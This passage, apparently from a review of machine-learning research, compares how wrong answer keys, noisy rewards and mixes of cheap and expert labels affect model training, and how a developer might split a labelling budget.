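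The choice of test also matters. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards, for which J is zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, nearly as much as the 29.1 points from correct rewards. Most of this gain disappeared on the 2025 AIME, and Llama models improved little or got worse. In another study they cite, the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. A model that has already seen the test may improve with almost any reward, so the most optimistic results about wrong keys may partly reflect memorised problems.

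### Correcting the rewards or the keys

If a developer knows how often the checker is wrong, it can adjust the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two ways of doing this. Let ρ₀ be the false positive rate and ρ₁ the false negative rate. Their *backward correction* replaces each reward with

(reward − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

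With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, an accepted solution gets a corrected reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. Right solutions are accepted 80% of the time and wrong ones 10%, so their average rewards are exactly 1 and 0. The denominator equals J, which is close to 0 when the checker is nearly useless, so the corrected rewards then become very large and erratic.

The *forward correction* avoids this division and needs only the false negative rate, ρ₁. It gives accepted solutions a weight of ρ₁ and rejected ones ρ₁ − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. The weights average zero for right solutions and −0.7 for wrong ones, which on average moves the student in the same direction as clean rewards would. Either correction has to replace GRPO's usual advantage, because computing that advantage would cancel the correction.

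The backward and forward corrections both worked well against a faulty checker. In one test, the checker rejected right answers much more often in certain formats. Training without a correction lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on six mathematics benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%, but the backward correction raised it to 31.2% and the forward correction to 31.9%. The gains were smaller with a real rule-based checker. Cai and colleagues had a small language model recheck some of the rejected solutions to estimate the false negative rate, and the forward correction then added 1.4 to 2.4 points for four student models. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates both error rates from a small set of checked examples, which a developer who rechecks a sample of labels would already have.

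This forward correction failed in Zhu and Kang's experiments, even though they gave it the true share of wrong keys. It applies the same weights to every problem, so it doesn't separate the 30% of problems where the key is wrong from the 70% where it is right. Knowing the error rate of a set of keys helps a buyer decide what to pay for them, but it doesn't make the wrong ones safe to train on.

Yang and colleagues try to replace the wrong keys instead. They track the student's most common answer to each problem over several passes. If the answer stays the same and its share of the attempts keeps growing, it becomes the new key. The method relies on their observation that early in training, the student gets better even at problems with wrong keys because of what it learns from the others. With half the keys wrong, the method raised Qwen3-4B-Base's mathematics average from 36.1% to 44.9% for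 inactive keys and from 35.5% to 41.9% for active ones. Over 90% of the answers it selected were right.

The gains were much smaller for the eight-billion-parameter version of the same model, at 0.3 and 1.2 points. The method is also least suited to the problems the developer needs specialists for. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the student's majority answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 problems but 73% of AIME 2024 problems. If the student confidently makes a common mistake, replacing the key could overwrite a specialist's right answer.

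### What wrong keys cost on hard problems

Gupta and Joshi's review describes no training study that raises both the share of wrong keys and the difficulty of the problems. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, wrong keys lowered scores about as much on AIME as on MATH-500, but that comparison varies the difficulty of the test, not of the training problems. The effect of a given error rate in the keys to hard problems therefore has to be estimated from experiments on easier ones.

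For mathematics, if the loss rises evenly from 1.5 points at 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points at 100%, it is about 3.3 points at 30%. For database queries, the loss was 5.7 to 12.1 points at 62% wrong keys, so it would be about 3 to 6 points at 30% if it is proportional. A developer whose specialists get 30% of the keys wrong should therefore expect to lose about three to six points, compared with about one to two points if they get 10% wrong.

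The loss could be larger on hard problems because of how GRPO determines what the student learns from. In the table below, the student makes eight attempts at each problem, and every wrong key matches a mistake the student makes. The success rates are invented.

| Problems | Student is right | Student makes the expert's mistake | Wrong keys | Mixed groups that have a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
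| Easy | 80% | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| Hard | 5% | 40% | 10% | 24% |
| Hard | 5% | 40% | 30% | 56% |

On the hard problems, a right key produces a mixed group only 34% of the time, but a wrong key that matches a popular mistake does so 98% of the time. If 30% of keys were wrong and all of them matched a popular mistake, more than half of the groups that affect training would reward a mistake. That is close to the worst case. If only one wrong key in five matched the student's common mistake and the rest matched nothing, the share would be 20%.

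Nobody knows how often specialists and models make the same mistakes. An outdated formula that appears in many textbooks would probably produce an active key, because the student was trained on those textbooks. A typing error would usually produce an inactive one. A developer can estimate the proportion of wrong keys that are active by rechecking a sample of keys and counting how many of the wrong ones match an answer the student gave.

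On hard science questions, a checker may also reject right answers even when the key is correct. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers recognise 86% to 93% of right answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% in general science, where there are more ways to write the same answer. A developer could ask specialists to list acceptable alternatives or write questions with numerical answers. Using a language model as the judge is riskier. In the experiments by Cai and colleagues, all four students did worse with a small judge model than with the rule-based checker, by 1 to 11 points.

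For RLVR, the evidence favours buying fewer keys and checking them. Yang and colleagues' student did better with 800 keys, 10% of them wrong, than with 4,000 keys, half of them wrong, by four points for inactive keys but only 0.4 points for active ones. With $10,000, the developer could buy one answer to each of 400 questions, with about 120 wrong, or two answers to each of 200. If the specialists each get 30% wrong independently and never make the same mistake, they agree on 98 of the 200, and all 98 answers are correct. Those 98 questions would be easier than average, but students in the medical experiment got most of their gain from ten questions, so 98 clean keys may well be enough.

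Rechecking only the suspicious keys would take less work, and the student's attempts can help identify them. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined programming tasks where tests serve as the answer key. Tasks with tests that wrongly rejected correct programs made up about 20% of the groups that affected training, but 69% of the groups in which every attempt failed. When the researchers removed the faulty checks from 29 of the flawed tasks and reran the failed programs, 31% of them passed. That supports starting with the questions that the student never solves, especially if its attempts keep agreeing on another answer. Some of the checking budget should still go to a random sample, because this approach would miss wrong keys that the student sometimes matches, where it appears to be learning.

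## Experiments that split a budget between cheap and careful labels

A developer who rechecks only some of the keys pays more for some labels than for others. Mallen and Belrose measured how best to divide a budget between careful and weak labels, using yes-or-no versions of existing language tasks, mostly common-sense and reading questions. A careful label is the correct answer and costs a notional $1. Relative to that, a weak label costs $0.50, $0.10 or $0.01. The weak labels come from Qwen-1.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on 8,000 correct answers to the same task.

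The student was the base version of Llama-3-8B. It trained on weak labels until its results on held-out examples stopped improving, and then on careful labels for a different set of examples. The held-out labels also counted towards the budget. The table gives the best result for each budget when weak labels cost ten cents each, averaged over three tasks. The numbers of labels are calculated from the rounded shares, assuming each budget was spent in full.

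| Budget | Best accuracy | Weak share of the labels | Weak labels | Careful labels | Weak share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | all | 650 | 0 | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | nine-tenths | about 1,220 | about 135 | about half |
| $1,025 | 82% | three-tenths | about 420 | about 980 | 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | none | 0 | 4,097 | 0% |

Mallen and Belrose describe three regimes. On a small budget, it is best to buy only weak labels (the *quantity-dominant* regime), and on a large one, only careful labels (*quality-dominant*). In the *mixed* regime between them, buying both gives a better model than spending the same money on either alone. When results are averaged over five tasks instead of three, the mixed regime runs from $256 to $512, and careful labels alone are best from $1,024 upward.

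The mixed regime exists because weak labels stop helping before the student has learned everything it could. A budget of $65 buys either 650 weak labels or 65 careful ones, and 65 are too few to train this student. The weak labels are right often enough to improve it. After a thousand or so, the student has learned most of what it can from them, and a careful label adds more per dollar even at ten times the price. Once the developer can afford thousands of careful labels, the weak ones are unnecessary. The squared rule for noisy labels doesn't predict this pattern because it doesn't account for diminishing returns.

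### How much the mixture gains

When weak labels cost fifty cents each, the best purchase for $1,025 contained none and gave 80%. The mixture with ten-cent weak labels therefore gained two points over buying no weak labels, about as much as the scores varied from run to run.

The gain at $257 looks much larger, but most of it disappeared when Mallen and Belrose put two labelled examples in the prompt with every question. Without those examples, the best ten-cent mixture scored 77%. The best result with fifty-cent weak labels was 63%, so 257 careful labels alone can't have done better than that, and the ten-cent mixture beat them by at least 14 points. With the examples, careful labels alone scored 73%, though this varied by ten points between runs. The two examples had weak labels, and the quality of those labels hardly mattered. The examples probably showed the student what the task was,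 which it would otherwise have had to work out from hundreds of labels. A developer should try adding examples to the prompt before buying any weak labels, since it costs almost nothing.

Making weak labels even cheaper widens the range of budgets over which a mix of weak and careful labels is best, but it doesn't remove the limit on how much a model can learn from weak ones. In a variant of the method where weak labels cost one cent each, $65 spent on them gave 75%, and four times that budget gave 76%. The best purchase for $1,025 was still nine-tenths weak. The best purchase for $4,097 again contained no weak labels, even though each careful label cost as much as a hundred weak ones.

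Mixing weak and careful labels helped less when the weak labels were better. Weak labels from a four-billion-parameter model worked better on their own than those from a half-billion-parameter model, so there was less for careful labels to correct.

Mallen and Belrose also tried choosing which examples should get careful labels. After the weak stage, they picked the ones the student was least sure about, with probabilities closest to 50%. With a budget of $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, but it made no difference at larger budgets. The two-point gain is uncertain, and the developer would have to go to the considerable trouble of pausing training while specialists label the chosen examples.

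### Larger students need fewer careful labels

The boundaries between the regimes depend heavily on the student model. Mallen and Belrose repeated the experiment on a yes-or-no version of MMLU, with weak labels that were 70% accurate. Neither 256 nor 1,024 careful labels reliably elicited Llama-3-8B's knowledge, but both amounts elicited most of Llama-3-70B's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with only ten careful labels, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, so they couldn't find a budget at which weak labels would have helped.

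GPT-4o-mini had already been trained for questions like these, and OpenAI's service may include steps that the researchers' own training code doesn't. Still, the trend matches LIMO and s1K, where small sets worked best with large students. The trend also makes the dollar amounts in the table a poor guide for current models. The 400 specialist answers that $10,000 buys would fall in the mixed regime for Llama-3-8B if they were all correct. For a much stronger student, 400 careful labels could be more than enough, and adding weak ones would be wasted effort.

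This reasoning only holds for elicitation. Mallen and Belrose argue that their tasks involve elicitation, because a few dozen or a few hundred labels let the student answer unrelated new questions. Nobody has measured where the regimes would lie for a student that has to learn the subject from the labels.

The budgets also exclude the cost of the 8,000 correct labels that trained the weak model. At $1 each, these would cost almost twice the largest budget in the table. A developer who uses an existing model as the cheap labeller avoids that expense, but that model's mistakes may differ from those in the experiment.

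The most important limitation for this comparison is that both kinds of label are for problems of the same difficulty. The experiment can help someone divide the money for hard problems between the two kinds of label, but not decide how much money to set aside for hard problems. Mallen and Belrose list easy-to-hard generalization among the things still to try.

### Checking old labels or buying new ones

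Careful labels are often quick labels that someone has checked. *Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared three ways to spend a budget of 12,000 crowdworker answers: label 12,000 examples once each; label 4,000 examples three times each and take the majority; or label 10,000 examples once each, train a model on them, and get two more answers for each of the 1,000 examples that looked most likely to be mislabeled. The best method it tested for finding those 1,000 was to pick the examples with the largest training loss, meaning that the trained model gave the crowdworker's label a very low probability.

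The table gives average scores over the trained models. The last column is for 12,000 examples with fully checked labels, which would have cost at least three times the budget.

| Task | 12,000 labelled once | 4,000 labelled three times | 10,000 labelled once, 1,000 rechecked | 12,000 fully checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| Inference between sentences | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 | 59.6 |
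| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Questions about news articles | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 | 30.1 |

Labelling everything three times was the worst choice on every task, as the theory of repeated labelling predicts when new examples are free. Rechecking suspicious labels scored 0.1 to 0.7 points higher than buying new ones. Each of these gains could easily be due to chance, because scores typically varied by 0.5 points between runs on the first two tasks and by 4.5 on the news questions, and each average covers only three runs per model.

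The choice of what to recheck mattered more. When Chen and colleagues rechecked 1,000 random examples instead, one of their models scored 0.5 to 1.4 points lower than when they spent the whole budget on new examples. On the sentiment task, 57% of the labels with the largest loss were wrong. Only 19% of the labels picked by another method were wrong, and rechecking them produced a model no better than one trained without any rechecking. The best split on this task was to label 8,000 examples once and recheck 2,000 of them, which put a third of the budget into rechecking.

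In each of these tasks, even checking every label added at most 1.5 points. Checking could add more if 30% of a specialist's answers are wrong. But, as Forouzesh and Thiran point out, wrong labels are harder to pick out among hard examples. In Chen and colleagues' sentiment task, 43% of checks were wasted, and the share would probably be higher in graduate-level chemistry.

Errors may also matter more as the budget grows. Markov (*How Does Label Noise Affect the Learning Curves of Graph Neural Networks?*, 2026) trained small networks to sort linked items into categories, such as research papers that cite one another. With 10% of the labels wrong, results on the papers were indistinguishable from those with clean labels until the training set exceeded 40 to 160 labels, depending on how the errors arose. With 30% or more wrong, noise did more harm as the training set grew. It did the most harm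 when the errors were concentrated on papers that were atypical of their field, which a tired specialist might misclassify.

In his bachelor's thesis, Markov recommends cleaning existing labels over buying more noisy ones once the noise is more than moderate. He doesn't compare the two at equal cost, and his networks had no pretraining on text. But his recommendation fits the shift from quantity to quality that Mallen and Belrose found.

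### How few clean labels can be enough

Some evidence suggests that careful labels become the better purchase much sooner than Llama-3-8B's results imply. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested *weak supervision*, in which simple rules label a large collection automatically. A rule might mark every film review that contains the word "terrible" as negative. Researchers had reported good results from elaborate ways of training on such labels, but they had used clean labels to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep.

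Without those clean labels, the methods did no better than the rules themselves. Training directly on the clean labels usually worked better than using them to support the weak-supervision methods. On film reviews, training on 20 clean labels, ten per class, gave a better model than one of the best weak-supervision methods, which used about 20,000 weak labels and the same 20 clean ones to choose its settings. Tasks that required marking names in text needed more clean data, between 50 and 400 sentences.

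Zhu and colleagues then trained on the weak labels first and the clean ones second, as Mallen and Belrose later did. With five clean labels per class, this simple procedure worked about as well as the elaborate methods or better. But with 50 per class, or 500 cleanly labeled sentences for tasks that involve marking names, training on the weak labels first added less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

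This seems to contradict the $65 row of the first table, where 650 weak labels were more useful than 65 careful ones. The difference in tasks may be part of the reason. A pretrained model needs very little help to tell a good review from a bad one, whereas choosing the right answer to a common-sense question was harder for Llama-3-8B to learn. The weak labels also differ, because a keyword rule makes systematic mistakes and a small fine-tuned model probably makes more varied ones.

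Zhu and colleagues also tested which clean labels corrected these mistakes by varying how often the clean label matched the rule's label for the same example. Results were best when the two matched about half the time, and fell substantially once they matched more than 70% of the time. A clean label that matches the weak one provides no training signal against a bad rule the student has learned.

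If a cheap labeller is right 90% of the time, a careful label on a randomly chosen example will usually match the cheap one. Careful labels are more useful on examples where the cheap labels are likely to be wrong, but the developer still needs a way to find those examples.

### Sending uncertain items to specialists

When a model is the cheap labeller, its confidence offers one way to do that. In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025) have a model label every item and give each label an uncertainty score. Experts label a random sample, which the method uses to estimate how many errors would remain if the model's labels were kept for every item below a given uncertainty. It then sets the highest cutoff that keeps the estimated error, plus a safety margin, within a chosen limit, and experts label everything above the cutoff. In the experiments below, the final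 labels could disagree with the experts on no more than 5% of items, with a probability of 95%.

| Items | Model's error rate on its own | Expert labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | 38% | 14% |
| Headlines on global warming | 25% | 28% |
| Misinformation | 19% | 18% |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 22% | 60% |

The savings depend on how well a model's confidence tracks its errors, as well as on its error rate. GPT-4o made fewer errors on misinformation than an image model made on the photographs, but saved less than a third as many expert labels. On political bias, Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8% and GPT-4o alone saved 14%. The saving rose to 42% when Candès and colleagues trained a small router to choose between the two models for each article and estimate how reliable the chosen answer was.

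If the results for the articles held for graduate-level questions, the $10,000 that pays for 400 specialist answers would cover about 460 to 690 questions. That is a useful gain, but much smaller than the difference between a cent and $25 might suggest. It could be smaller still, because the questions left for specialists would be harder than average and take them longer.

The guarantee also assumes that the experts are right. If they got 30% of their answers wrong, a set that disagreed with them on 5% of items could be up to 35% wrong. The guarantee limits errors in the labels but doesn't measure how much a student learns from them.

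*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann et al., 2026) compared human and GPT-5.2 labels for training models to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Crowdworkers labelled 3,800 comments for $316, about eight cents each, and GPT-5.2 labelled about 25,000 for $28. The researchers trained four small language models on each set and scored them with macro-F1, which gives the rare hostile comments as much weight as the others. Three of the four models scored higher with GPT-5.2's labels, by 0.024 to 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fourth scored 0.022 higher with the human labels.

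When the training sets were the same size, GPT-5.2's cheap labels worked about as well as the crowdworkers' or better, so they weren't clearly less accurate. Only one crowdworker labelled each training comment, and crowdworkers often disagreed about what counts as hostile. So the study doesn't show how many cheap labels make up for one careful label by a specialist, and Hakimi and colleagues didn't test a mixture.

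Using more labels also didn't remove GPT-5.2's systematic errors. It marked comments about border control as hostile 49 percentage points more often than people did. These comments were too few to affect the overall score, but a developer who cared about that topic would need people to label them. Students trained on the model's labels were also more confident when they were wrong, which makes their mistakes harder to find by looking for uncertain answers. Choosing uncertain or varied comments to label was not reliably better than choosing at random, whoever supplied the labels, so the two-point gain that Mallen and Belrose got from choosing uncertain examples may not carry over to other tasks.

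Better instructions helped more. GPT-5.2's labels improved when the prompt asked separately whether a comment was about immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed them negatively. With 3,800 labels, this raised the students' scores by 0.018 to 0.050, at hardly any extra cost. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses experts' time to improve the instructions. Experts comment on items where several models disagree, and the models use the comments to revise the instructions for labelling everything else. The revised instructions eventually worked better than ones experts wrote by hand. This approach suits tasks where the hard part is deciding what a category means, but it would help less with a chemistry question that the model can't solve.

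The same division of work can save money among models when no specialist is needed. In *From LLM-anation to LLM-orchestrator* (2025), small models label the items they agree on and a large model checks the rest, which cost 74% less than having GPT-3.5-turbo label everything. But the saving is a fraction of a cent per label, which hardly matters to someone paying specialists $25.

### The missing experiment

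None of the studies discussed here varies difficulty, price and noise together. Hase and colleagues tested price and noise separately, and He, Yin and Peng didn't hold the cost constant, even in their mixtures. *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget* (2025) describes a problem close to the developer's. Each question-expert pair has its own price, and the aim is to choose the pairs that most improve a fine-tuned model within the budget. An experiment on easy and hard labels would also need each pair's error rate and a measure of how well training on easy questions transfers to hard ones.

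The cheapest version could use mathematics problems that already have difficulty ratings and correct solutions. Researchers would train a student on every combination of 0, 100, 400 or 1,600 easy labels and 0, 100, 400 or 1,600 hard labels, with 0%, 10% or 30% of the hard labels wrong. This would take 39 training runs after removing duplicates, or 78 if they test both answer keys and traces. The wrong labels should come from people or models that failed the problems, since invented errors could be easier or harder to learn from than real ones.

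The researchers wouldn't need extra runs to test different prices, because price only determines which combinations of labels a budget can buy. If a hard label costs four times as much as an easy one, 1,600 easy labels cost the same as 400 hard ones, and the researchers can compare those two runs. At 16 to one, close to the lower ratio from *Cost-of-Pass* for graduate-level and grade-school answers, they would compare 1,600 easy labels with 100 hard ones. Mixtures of equal cost fall between these, so the same runs would also show when a mixture is worth buying.

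Researchers would have to buy specialist labels to find out whether the results hold for them. At $25 per answer, two independent answers to each of 1,600 existing graduate-level questions would cost $80,000. They could then train one student model on the first answer to each question and another on only the answers on which both specialists agreed. This would vary the label noise without adding artificial errors.

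The test set would probably cost more than the training labels. With the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, two equally good students can differ by almost ten points just because of which questions are in the test. That gap is larger than most of the effects in this literature. A thousand questions would reduce it to about four points, but at GPQA's $268 per question they would cost $268,000.
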